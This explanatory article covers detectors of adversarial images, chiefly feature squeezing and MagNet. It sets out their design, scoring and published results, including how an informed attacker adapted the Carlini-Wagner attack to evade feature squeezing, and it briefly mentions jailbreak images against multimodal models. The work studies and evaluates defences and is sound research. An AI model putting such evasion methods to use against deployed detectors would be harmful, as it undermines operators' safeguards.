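# Feature squeezing, MagNet and prediction-inconsistency detectors for adversarial images

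## Adversarial images and the idea of comparing two predictions

A prediction-inconsistency detector looks for adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It runs the classifier on an image as received and again on an altered copy, which might be blurred or have its colours rounded, and flags the image if the two predictions differ too much. The two best-known detectors of this kind are *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which alters the copy with simple fixed filters, and *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which uses a neural network trained to reproduce ordinary images. Later groups applied the comparison to jailbreak images, which lead a model that takes images and text to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

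### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, given as a list of pixel values, and returns one number for each class. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final softmax step converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. This list, f(x), is the prediction vector, and the class with the largest entry is the label.

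Most of the experiments use three public image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Szegedy and colleagues first reported in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could flip a network's label. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), where the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value was changed by about 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. An image x' is an adversarial example for an image x if the classifier labelled x correctly, gives x' a different label, and the distance between x and x' is at most some limit ε. In a targeted attack, the wrong label must also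 be one the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

A network can misclassify an adversarial image with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel of MNIST digits by at most 0.25, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Rejecting uncertain predictions would have let nearly all of those errors through, which is one reason to look for another sign of tampering.

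### How large an alteration is

The limit ε only has meaning for a specific measure of distance. Papers use four norms, all computed on the difference between the two images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

- L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel value. A limit on it lets the attacker alter the whole image, but no value by more than the limit.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares. It stays small when many pixels change a little.
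- L0 is the number of pixels changed. The attacker may do anything at all to those few.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. It limits the total amount of change, however the attacker spreads it, and tends to favour changes to few pixels.

Attacks that fool the same classifier can alter images in very different ways, depending on the norm used to measure the change. Xu and colleagues ran several versions of one family of attacks on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity version changed 99% of the pixels, and the largest change averaged 0.012, or about three steps out of 255. The L0 version changed 1.9% of the pixels and altered at least one value by 0.65. A filter that removes the first kind of alteration may do nothing to the second. The size of the change needed also depends on the dataset. The L-infinity version needed 0.251 on MNIST, about twenty times as much as on CIFAR-10. A distortion figure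 is therefore close to useless without its norm and dataset. None of these norms faithfully measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which used three of them.

### The attacks that serve as tests

In this literature, an attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example. It usually uses the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Seven attacks appear repeatedly.

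The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind within the same L-infinity limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to repeat that search from random starting points within the limit. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and moves the image just across it. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a small number of influential pixels by a large amount.

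Carlini and Wagner's attack treats the search for an adversarial image as an optimisation problem, with one term for the size of the distortion and another for the classifier's mistake. It comes in L0, L2 and L-infinity versions. Its confidence setting, κ, is the margin by which the wrong class's logit should exceed that of its closest rival. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong class. A higher setting pushes it further in but requires more distortion. The elastic-net attack EAD (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) adds an L1 penalty to the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and is identical to it when the penalty's weight is zero.

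These attacks differ considerably in strength. Against Xu and colleagues' MNIST classifier, FGSM succeeded on 46% of the images, while the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner succeeded on all of them.

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this transferability in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Examples made at a high confidence setting tend to transfer better.

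### Three families of detector

By 2017, attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly produced disappointing results, and several groups turned to detecting them instead, which seemed easier. Xu and colleagues grouped the proposed detection methods into three families.

Detectors based on sample statistics check whether an input resembles ordinary data. Grosse and colleagues used a statistical test that compares two sets of images, so it needs many examples at once and cannot be used to check a single image. Others estimated how close an input is to the training images in the network's internal representation.

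A trained detector is a second classifier that learns to tell adversarial from ordinary inputs. Metzen and colleagues attached such a network to a middle layer of the original classifier. The method needs many adversarial examples and tends to learn features specific to the attack that produced them. Meng and Chen pointed to signs of this in Metzen's results, where a detector trained on faint alterations flagged many normal images and one trained on strong alterations missed faint ones.

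Prediction inconsistency, the third family, looks for disagreement among several predictions about the same input. An early example is *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), which used networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Feinman and colleagues left it on, passed each input through the network 50 times with different units missing each time, and treated high variance among the 50 outputs as a sign that the input was adversarial. Their method alters the network, whereas feature squeezing and MagNet alter the image. Their complete detector also included a density estimate from the sample-statistics family, so its headline result (85–93% ROC-AUC, a measure explained below) does not show how well disagreement alone would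 have worked.

The people who made this classification were proposing a detector of the third family, so their criticisms of the other two may be biased. Their point about training data still holds, because a detector set up without adversarial examples cannot overfit to them.

### The common scheme

Let t be some transformation of an image, and let D measure the difference between two prediction vectors. The detector computes

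D(f(x), f(t(x)))

and flags x if the result exceeds a threshold. Feature squeezing uses filters for t and the L1 distance between the vectors for D; MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through a simpler internal representation, and a different measure of divergence.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, cat, dog and bird, and D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two predictions. An unaltered photograph of a cat might get (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) as received and (0.94, 0.04, 0.02) after filtering, a difference of 0.06. An adversarial image of a cat might get (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) as received, a confident prediction of "dog", and (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) after the filter disrupts the alteration. The difference is then 1.80 out of a possible 2. Any threshold between 0.06 and 1.80 separates the two images.

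The operator sets the threshold by running the detector on ordinary images and picking a value that only a small share of them exceed. Xu and colleagues aimed for at most 5%. This step uses no adversarial images, so the operator doesn't need to know the attack in advance, though the detector's designers may still choose the transformation by testing it on known attacks.

Xu and colleagues named two properties that the transformation must have. It must reverse the effect of the alteration on adversarial examples, and it must leave the classifier's predictions on ordinary images mostly unchanged. These requirements conflict. A transformation that does nothing meets the second perfectly but detects nothing, while one that turns every picture uniformly grey destroys both the attack and the picture. Detection requires slightly less than the first property suggests, because a change in the prediction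 is enough to raise an alarm. The prediction has to return to the correct class only if the system is going to use the second answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples partly explains why a transformation might remove an attack's effect without harming the visible content. Consider a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so imperceptible shifts can add up to a large change. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and their expected effect is zero. The attack therefore depends on coordinating many small changes, which a filter might disrupt while leaving the visible content intact. Meng and Chen argued that natural images occupy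 a thin surface within the space of all possible images, that adversarial images lie off it, and that a network trained to reproduce natural images will move adversarial ones back towards it. Both arguments are intuitions about typical cases, and Wiyatno and colleagues still described the cause of adversarial examples as an open question in 2019.

Filtering an image and then classifying it amounts to using a second classifier, f(t(x)), closely related to the first. The detector works when an attack on the first classifier fails to transfer to the second. If both classifiers give the same wrong answer for the altered image, D is small and the detector does not flag it. This happens because D measures only how stable a prediction is under t, and a wrong prediction can be stable.

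### Scoring a detector

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Including failed attacks, which are altered images that the classifier still labels correctly, lowers this rate because the two predictions usually stay close together on those images. Xu and colleagues exclude them unless they state otherwise. For MagNet as a whole, Meng and Chen report the share of adversarial examples that it either flags or classifies correctly. That share can be high even when the detector alone catches few of them, so it is not comparable to a detection rate.

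The false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that the detector flags by mistake. At a rate of 5%, a detector that checks a million images, a hundred of them adversarial, raises about 50,000 false alarms and at most a hundred true ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, thought a defender would probably need a rate well below 1%.

Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image, so it is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. ROC-AUC is useful for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold. But it also averages over thresholds that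 nobody would use, so a detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still catch few adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%.

### What the attacker knows

Each of these figures describes a detector against a particular attacker. In the tests considered here, the attacker knows the classifier completely, but knowledge of the detector varies. The papers use conflicting names for these levels of knowledge. "Black-box" is the most confusing, since it can mean an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists or one who knows nearly everything about it. In the review by Wiyatno and colleagues, it has a third meaning, an attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) distinguishes the first two meanings most clearly.

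| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Other names in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Static | None, or none that the attacker uses | "Oblivious" (Carlini and Wagner); "black-box" (Meng and Chen) |
| Grey-box | Its design and how its makers trained it, but not the trained parameters | "Black-box" (Carlini and Wagner) |
| Fully informed | Everything, parameters included | "White-box" |

Grey-box and fully informed attackers are both adaptive, meaning they design the image to get past the detector as well as the classifier. A grey-box attacker can train a substitute detector in the same way as the original, attack the substitute, and rely on the attack transferring to the original. The grey-box category makes most sense for detectors with learned parameters, such as MagNet. A fixed filter has little to conceal except its settings, and an attacker who knows those is fully informed.

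A static attacker only has to get an image mislabeled while staying within the distortion limit. An adaptive attacker must also keep D below the threshold in the same image. Xu and colleagues argued that this is much harder. They objected to success rates that ignore the distortion limit, because an attacker who can change any pixel by any amount can eventually force almost any answer, often with a picture that no person would accept as genuine.

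## Feature squeezing: how it works and what it caught

Feature squeezing makes the altered copy with a fixed filter, called a squeezer, and does not change the classifier. Xu and colleagues at the University of Virginia presented the method at the NDSS security conference in February 2018, with three kinds of squeezer and a rule for combining them. Each squeezer can be written in a few lines of Python with standard libraries, and the operator has to train only one threshold.

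### Why a smaller input space might help

A greyscale pixel stored in 8 bits has 256 possible values, and a colour pixel, with 8 bits each for red, green and blue, has about 16.8 million. People need far fewer to recognise a picture. They read handwritten digits just as well in pure black and white, and can hardly tell a photograph with 16 levels per colour from the original. Xu and colleagues argued that the extra values help an attacker, because among the many images that look the same to a person, there is probably one that the classifier gets wrong. A squeezer maps many of those images to a single image, which leaves the attacker fewer to choose from.

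How much detail a squeezer can safely remove depends on the image. Rounding a greyscale pixel to 1 bit reduces its possible values from 256 to 2, and digits stay legible. In a colour photograph, rounding each colour channel to 1 bit visibly degrades the image, because each pixel goes from 16,777,216 possible values to 8.

The argument has some theoretical support, partly from the same group. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) compared the features that a classifier extracts from an image with those a person uses for the same task. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, a classifier is open to adversarial examples if it uses all of the person's features and even one more. This holds however accurate the classifier is, because an attacker can change the image along the extra feature without a person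 noticing. A classifier that uses only some of the person's features, and no others, is robust but inaccurate, and in the extreme case it gives every image the same label.

A squeezer works on pixels, though, and the theorem is about features inside the classifier, so the theorem doesn't show that rounding colours removes the features an attacker exploits and spares the ones the classifier needs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) makes this more doubtful. It argues that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on features that do help to predict the label but that a small alteration can overturn. If so, removing these features would lower accuracy, and keeping them would leave the classifier vulnerable. Xu and colleagues offered their own argument only as an intuition, so the case for squeezing rests on the experiments.

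### Three ways to squeeze an image

The simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth. To bring a pixel value between 0 and 1 down to i bits, the program multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds the result to a whole number, and divides by 2^i − 1 again. The output is on the same scale as the input, so the classifier can take it without modification. With 4 bits the multiplier is 15:

| Pixel value | Times 15 | Rounded | Divided by 15 |
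|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 9.30 | 9 | 0.600 |
| 0.63 | 9.45 | 9 | 0.600 |
| 0.64 | 9.60 | 10 | 0.667 |

If an attacker raises this pixel from 0.62 to 0.63, squeezing removes the change. But squeezing enlarges a change from 0.62 to 0.64, from 0.02 to 0.067, because 0.64 is on the other side of a cutoff at about 0.633.

If an image's pixel values are spread evenly between the cutoffs, these two effects cancel out. A shift of 0.01 moves 15% of the values across a cutoff, and rounding changes each of those by 0.067, so the average change is still 0.01. Rounding therefore keeps the average size of the alteration but turns a smooth, coordinated shift into scattered, larger jumps, which may or may not spoil the attack.

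Rounding works much better when pixel values are far from the cutoffs, as most are in MNIST, where digits are nearly white on a nearly black background. The 1-bit filter has a single cutoff at 0.5, so a shift of 0.30 doesn't change the rounded value of a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80.

Median smoothing, the next squeezer, slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose a 3×3 window has five pixels at 0.2, three at 0.3, and a centre pixel that an attacker has changed to 1.0. The median is 0.2, so the altered value disappears, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.32 and keep a trace of the change. Median filters have long been used to remove "salt-and-pepper" noise (isolated black and white specks), and they keep the edges of objects fairly sharp.

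Xu and colleagues mostly used a 2×2 window and replaced the pixel in its lower right corner. The window's four values have two middle ones, and the program takes the larger. One altered pixel in the window therefore never produces an extreme output, but two bright ones can. At the image border, the program fills the window by mirroring pixels from inside the image.

Non-local means smoothing also averages, but over patches that look alike, even if they are some distance apart. For a patch p, the filter finds similar patches q₁, q₂ and so on within a larger search window, and replaces p with

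p′ = Σ w(p, qᵢ) · qᵢ

where the weights w add up to 1 and are larger for patches that resemble p more closely. If the noise in different patches is independent and averages zero, a plain average of sixteen patches has a quarter of the original noise, while the content they share remains. Three numbers describe the settings: "13-3-2" means a search window of 13×13 pixels, patches of 3×3, and a filter strength of 2. Xu and colleagues left this squeezer out on MNIST because it's hard to find similar patches in a picture of a single digit.

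### What the filters repaired

Before building a detector, Xu and colleagues checked how often the classifier gave the correct label after filtering alone. The CIFAR-10 figures show the drawback of each squeezer. They are averages over all the attacks, including failed ones.

| Squeezer | Correct on adversarial images | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| 5-bit rounding | 20.55% | 94.55% |
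| 4-bit rounding | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 53.00% | 91.18% |
| 2×2 median | 77.27% | 89.29% |

Squeezers that corrected more adversarial images always caused more errors on ordinary ones. Some of the fragile detail they removed may also help the classifier, though the classifier's lack of training on blurred pictures could have the same effect. The trade-off nearly disappeared on MNIST, where the 1-bit filter raised accuracy on the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 100% and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

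Developers can also combine a filter with other defenses. Xu and colleagues tried the 1-bit filter with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. On MNIST images altered by up to 0.4 per pixel, more than the 0.3 used in training, the adversarially trained network alone classified 14.84% correctly. An ordinary network with the filter classified 87.60% correctly, and the adversarially trained network with the filter classified 94.21% correctly.

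They nevertheless advised against relying on a filter alone. If every pixel in an image is just above or just below 0.5, a person sees plain grey, but the 1-bit filter can turn it into a sharp black-and-white picture of anything. A system that used only the prediction on the filtered copy would accept that picture. Comparing it with the prediction on the original reveals the problem, since the original is a grey square and the filtered copy is a clear picture.

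### From two predictions to an alarm

The score for one squeezer t is the L1 distance between the prediction vectors:

score = ‖f(x) − f(t(x))‖₁

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier assigns all its probability to one class before filtering and to another afterwards. Half the score is the amount of probability that moved between classes. Xu and colleagues considered other distances, such as the L2 norm and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), but left a comparison to future work.

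An operator doesn't usually know which attack to expect. The joint detector therefore computes a score for each squeezer and keeps the largest. Suppose there are three classes and an adversarial image gets (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) as received:

| Copy | Prediction vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5-bit rounding | (0.05, 0.94, 0.01) | 0.06 |
| 2×2 median | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 1.78 |
| Non-local means | (0.40, 0.57, 0.03) | 0.80 |

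The joint score is 1.78. An ordinary image might get (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) as received and (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) after median smoothing, a score of 0.10. If the other two filters give smaller scores, its joint score is also 0.10. Taking the maximum lets one effective squeezer flag an image, but it also lets the most destructive squeezer determine an ordinary image's score, which raises the false positive rate.

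In their conference talk, Xu and colleagues showed a picture of an aeroplane that the model classified as an "automobile" with 56.5% confidence after a JSMA attack. When they applied one smoothing filter, the model classified it correctly with 70.0% confidence. With the other filter, it classified the picture as a "ship" with 46.0% confidence. Both results differ from the prediction on the unfiltered image, and feature squeezing uses this disagreement to detect adversarial images.

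The 5% limit on false positives then determines the threshold. An earlier version of the work, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), tested the 2×2 median filter alone and chose the threshold that most accurately separated an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 95.27% of the adversarial images but also flagged 20.27% of the ordinary ones. These false positives were partly due to the classifier, which labelled only 78.3% of the first 1,000 ordinary images correctly and gave unstable predictions under filtering. The rule was also poorly suited to practical use, since it treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad and assumes that half of all images are adversarial.

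The thresholds show how much a squeezer changes predictions on ordinary images. The 1-bit filter on MNIST needed a threshold of only 0.0005, so it barely changed the predictions for 95% of ordinary digits. On CIFAR-10 the same filter needed 1.9997 out of a possible 2. It replaced one confident prediction with another on so many ordinary images that adversarial images hardly stood out, and it caught 1.3% of them. The 2×2 median filter needed 1.1296 on CIFAR-10, which means that for about one ordinary image in twenty, it moved more than half of the probability to other classes.

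### The tests and the headline results

Xu and colleagues attacked a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. The MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, labelled 68.36% of ordinary photographs correctly. For each network, the team took the first 100 test images that it classified correctly and altered each one with every attack.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks, counting each choice of target separately. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. JSMA and the three versions of Carlini-Wagner each ran with two targets, the next class in the list and the class with the lowest predicted probability. All the attackers were static, meaning they did not adapt to the defence. Where an attack had a suitable setting, the researchers tuned it to produce high-confidence errors. They dropped DeepFool on MNIST, where its images were unrecognisable,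 and JSMA on ImageNet, where it ran out of memory.

They then added an equal number of ordinary images and split the whole set in half at random, using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure the results. The joint detectors with the best results were these:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit depth | 1-bit | 5-bit | 5-bit |
| Median window | 2×2 | 2×2 | 2×2 |
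| Non-local means | none | 13-3-2 | 11-3-4 |
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| Detection rate, successful attacks | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| Detection rate, failed attacks | 20.00% | 22.22% | 25.00% |
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| ROC-AUC, successful attacks | 99.44% | 95.74% | 94.24% |

These were strong results for a method that needs so little computation, though a detector with three squeezers has to run the classifier four times on every image.

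On ImageNet, the detector had a higher false positive rate than its designers intended. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary images in one half of the data exceeded it, but it flagged 8.33% of those in the other half. Chance may explain part of the gap, since each half had only about 450 ordinary images, but an operator who sets a threshold this way can't count on getting the intended rate.

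The samples for individual attacks were even smaller, with only about 50 altered images per attack left to measure detection on each dataset. One image therefore shifts a detection rate by about two percentage points. Small differences between attacks' detection rates mean little, but the large ones are far beyond what chance would produce.

### Which squeezer caught which attack

The squeezers were meant to complement each other. Colour rounding removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) summarised this reasoning in *Adversarial Example Defenses* before defeating the method with an adaptive attack. The table gives the detection rates of single squeezers on successful attacks. For targeted attacks, the target is the next class.

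| Attack | MNIST, 1-bit | MNIST, 2×2 median | CIFAR-10, 5-bit | CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | CIFAR-10, non-local means (13-3-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 73.1% | 0% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 27.7% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100% | 100% | 37.7% | 98.1% | 84.9% |
| DeepFool | – | – | 50.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 94.4% | 80.9% | 97.9% | 91.5% |
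| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 55.6% | 82.2% | 9.6% | 98.1% | 7.7% |
| JSMA | 100% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 83.7% | 28.6% |

The MNIST results mostly fit this reasoning. The 1-bit filter removes the many moderate changes that FGSM and BIM make, but it can't undo the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner, which turns a few pixels from almost black to almost white. The median filter does better on those L0 images. The 1-bit filter still flagged 55.6% of them, though it didn't restore the correct label in any. The detection threshold of 0.0005 is so low that a tiny shift in probability exceeds it even when the label stays wrong.

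On CIFAR-10, the median filter was the best single squeezer, or tied for best, against every attack in the table, including those that change nearly every pixel. It caught 83.6% of all successful adversarial examples by itself. The joint detector, which adds rounding and non-local means, caught 84.5%, with most of the gain on DeepFool, where detection rose from 71.7% to 77.4%. Combining squeezers helped more on the other datasets. Compared with the best single squeezer, the joint detector raised detection from 90.3% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 81.6% to 85.9% on ImageNet.

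The gain may be small on CIFAR-10 because all the squeezers share one threshold. Used alone, 5-bit rounding could have a threshold of 0.33. The joint detector's threshold is 1.14 because the median filter's effect on ordinary images requires a higher one. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds to work better and planned to study them.

Non-local means did poorly against both L0 attacks on CIFAR-10. This is probably because a patch with an extreme pixel resembles few others, so the filter has little to average it with.

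### The attacks that got through

On CIFAR-10 the joint detector caught only 20.8% of the successful FGSM examples and 55.0% of the successful BIM examples. On ImageNet it caught 43.4% and 64.4%, respectively. Xu and colleagues were surprised, because FGSM and BIM are two of the oldest and simplest attacks in the set. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner took 225 seconds and almost never escaped detection.

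They suspected that FGSM and BIM make larger alterations than the newer attacks, and that their squeezers are suited to small ones. Their own measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Largest change (L-infinity) | L2 distortion | Detected by the joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 20.8% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, next class | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98.1% |

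BIM altered the images less than Carlini-Wagner by both measures, yet it escaped detection in 45% of cases, compared with about 2% for Carlini-Wagner. The wrong predictions averaged 95.3% confidence for BIM and 98.2% for Carlini-Wagner, so confidence doesn't explain the difference either.

The 2017 note suggests a better explanation. Xu and colleagues remarked that the Carlini-Wagner attacks are easy to disrupt partly because they change the image as little as possible. An alteration only just large enough to change the label may stop working after any disturbance. BIM instead keeps increasing the classifier's error within a fixed limit on distortion, even after the label has changed, which may leave the image far enough inside the wrong class to survive filtering. If so, squeezing works best against attacks that minimise distortion. Six of the eleven attacks in the CIFAR-10 average were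 versions of Carlini-Wagner, so the 84.53% figure depends heavily on which attacks were chosen.

Later tests by other groups, also with static attackers, mostly found the same weakness. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) reports that feature squeezing did well against Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks but poorly against FGSM and PGD, with detection success as low as 33%. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline, and on CIFAR-10 it distinguished adversarial from ordinary images with 86.0% accuracy for Carlini-Wagner, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM.

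The most extensive retest is *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), which used the same squeezers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of about 5%. On average, feature squeezing detected 94.61% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, close to the original result, but only 43.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These averages don't contradict the original figures, because they give much more weight to BIM and PGD and include larger alterations. For JSMA on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 78.2%, not far from the original 83.7%.

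One comparison, in *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025), doesn't fit the pattern. It found that feature squeezing caught 100% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10, 14% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 5% of FGSM examples, all with changes of at most 2/255. These rates cover every image the detector had accepted before the attack, so failed attacks may count as misses, which could explain the low figure for FGSM. The low figure for Carlini-Wagner is harder to explain, because that attack is usually the easiest to detect.

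### How the designers chose the combination

Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold using only ordinary images, but they chose the squeezers using adversarial images too. On each dataset, they tried several combinations, kept the one with the best detection results across all the attacks, and reported its performance on those same attacks. They held back no attacks to test how the chosen combination would do against new ones.

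This probably made the results look somewhat better than they would be against an unfamiliar attack. On ImageNet, the winning combination included 5-bit rounding, although 3-bit rounding did better alone (75.1% against 60.6%), and there was no obvious reason to prefer 5 bits before seeing the results. On CIFAR-10 the bias is likely to be small, because the median filter alone comes within a percentage point of the winning combination. But that filter was also chosen for how it did against these attacks, and an operator who picked 4-bit rounding instead would have caught 44.6% of the same examples.

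### Alarms when attacks are rare

In these tests half the images were altered. In ordinary use nearly all images are harmless, and Xu and colleagues warned that a detector with many false positives would then be useless for many security tasks. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is adversarial and that the detector catches 85% of those, with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 images:

| | Images | Alarms |
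|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 85 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Of the 5,080 alarms, 85 are true, or 1.7%. Catching every adversarial image would raise that share only to just under 2%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% without any loss of detection.

Detection fell when Xu and colleagues raised the threshold for a comparison with MagNet. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 61.88% of the successful adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1.28%. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, about 4.6% of the alarms would be true. On MNIST, it caught 78.75% at a false positive rate of 0.40%, which would make about 16% of the alarms true at the same prevalence. The experiments couldn't test much lower rates because they used about 500 ordinary images per dataset, so a single false alarm amounts to 0.2%.

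The harm from false alarms depends on what follows an alarm. Xu and colleagues mentioned a drone that returns to base, which is a serious disruption if nineteen out of twenty alarms are false. They also mentioned an online service that looks for malicious clients, where the operator can count alarms over time. The detector flagged 22.22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10, against 4.93% of ordinary images. If those rates held for every image a client sent, 50 failed attempts would produce about 11 alarms, and 50 ordinary images two or three. That is a much clearer signal than a single alarm, although the rate for failed attacks comes from very few images. The signal also depends on the attacker sending failed attempts to the service. The attackers in these tests had their own copy of the classifier, so they could have discarded their failures before sending anything.

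## Feature squeezing against stronger and informed attackers

The first informed attack on feature squeezing came in 2017, before the final version was published. Five researchers at UC Berkeley got every image they tried past an early version of the detector. Xu and colleagues responded by making the detection threshold much lower and limiting how much an attacker could change an image. In 2018, two other researchers beat the final version with attacks that were not designed to evade it.

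### A wrong label and a low score

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, Warren He, James Wei, Xinyun Chen, Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song assumed an attacker who knows both the classifier and the detector completely. An altered image counted as a success if the classifier gave it any wrong label and its detector score stayed below 0.3076. They drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and adapted the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to search for images that met both conditions.

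They first attacked each squeezer alone, counting an attack as successful if the classifier mislabelled the filtered copy. They found a successful adversarial image for every original against every defence in this table.

| What the image had to get past | MNIST, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with no defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1-bit on MNIST, 3-bit on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
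| Joint detector with both filters | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter, which had caught 83.6% of static attacks on CIFAR-10, did not make the informed attack any harder there. On MNIST, a larger 5×5 window even made the attack easier, with a mean distortion of 0.612, probably because that much blurring weakens the classifier. Rounding was a bigger obstacle because it hides the gradient that guides the search, so the team had to rely partly on luck and repeated attempts.

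In the table, beating the joint detector on CIFAR-10 took less distortion than beating rounding alone, which looks wrong. An image that passes the joint detector gets nearly the same predictions with and without rounding, so its rounded copy will usually fool the classifier too. The most likely explanation is that the search against rounding stopped well short of the best available image. All these distortions are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs, and the CIFAR-10 figures don't show whether combining the filters helped.

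Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distortion of 0.601 changes each value by about 0.011, or less than three steps out of 255. The same calculation for MNIST gives 0.17 per pixel, which is clearly visible. However, the BIM images in Xu and colleagues' static tests had an average L2 distortion of 4.758 on MNIST, and their FGSM images averaged 0.863 on CIFAR-10. Measured by L2 distortion, the informed attacker's images were no more distorted than some that Xu and colleagues had accepted as adversarial examples, though the classifiers were different.

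### Lower scores than ordinary images

The successful adversarial images for CIFAR-10 had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for unaltered images. The detector flags high scores, so the adversarial images were on average further from being flagged than the unaltered ones.

Scores run from 0 to 2, so the share of images above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds in that range, equals half the mean score. The mean scores therefore give an average detection rate of 8.4% and an average false positive rate of 11.3%. So at some thresholds the detector must flag a larger share of ordinary images than of adversarial ones, which is worse than flagging images at random.

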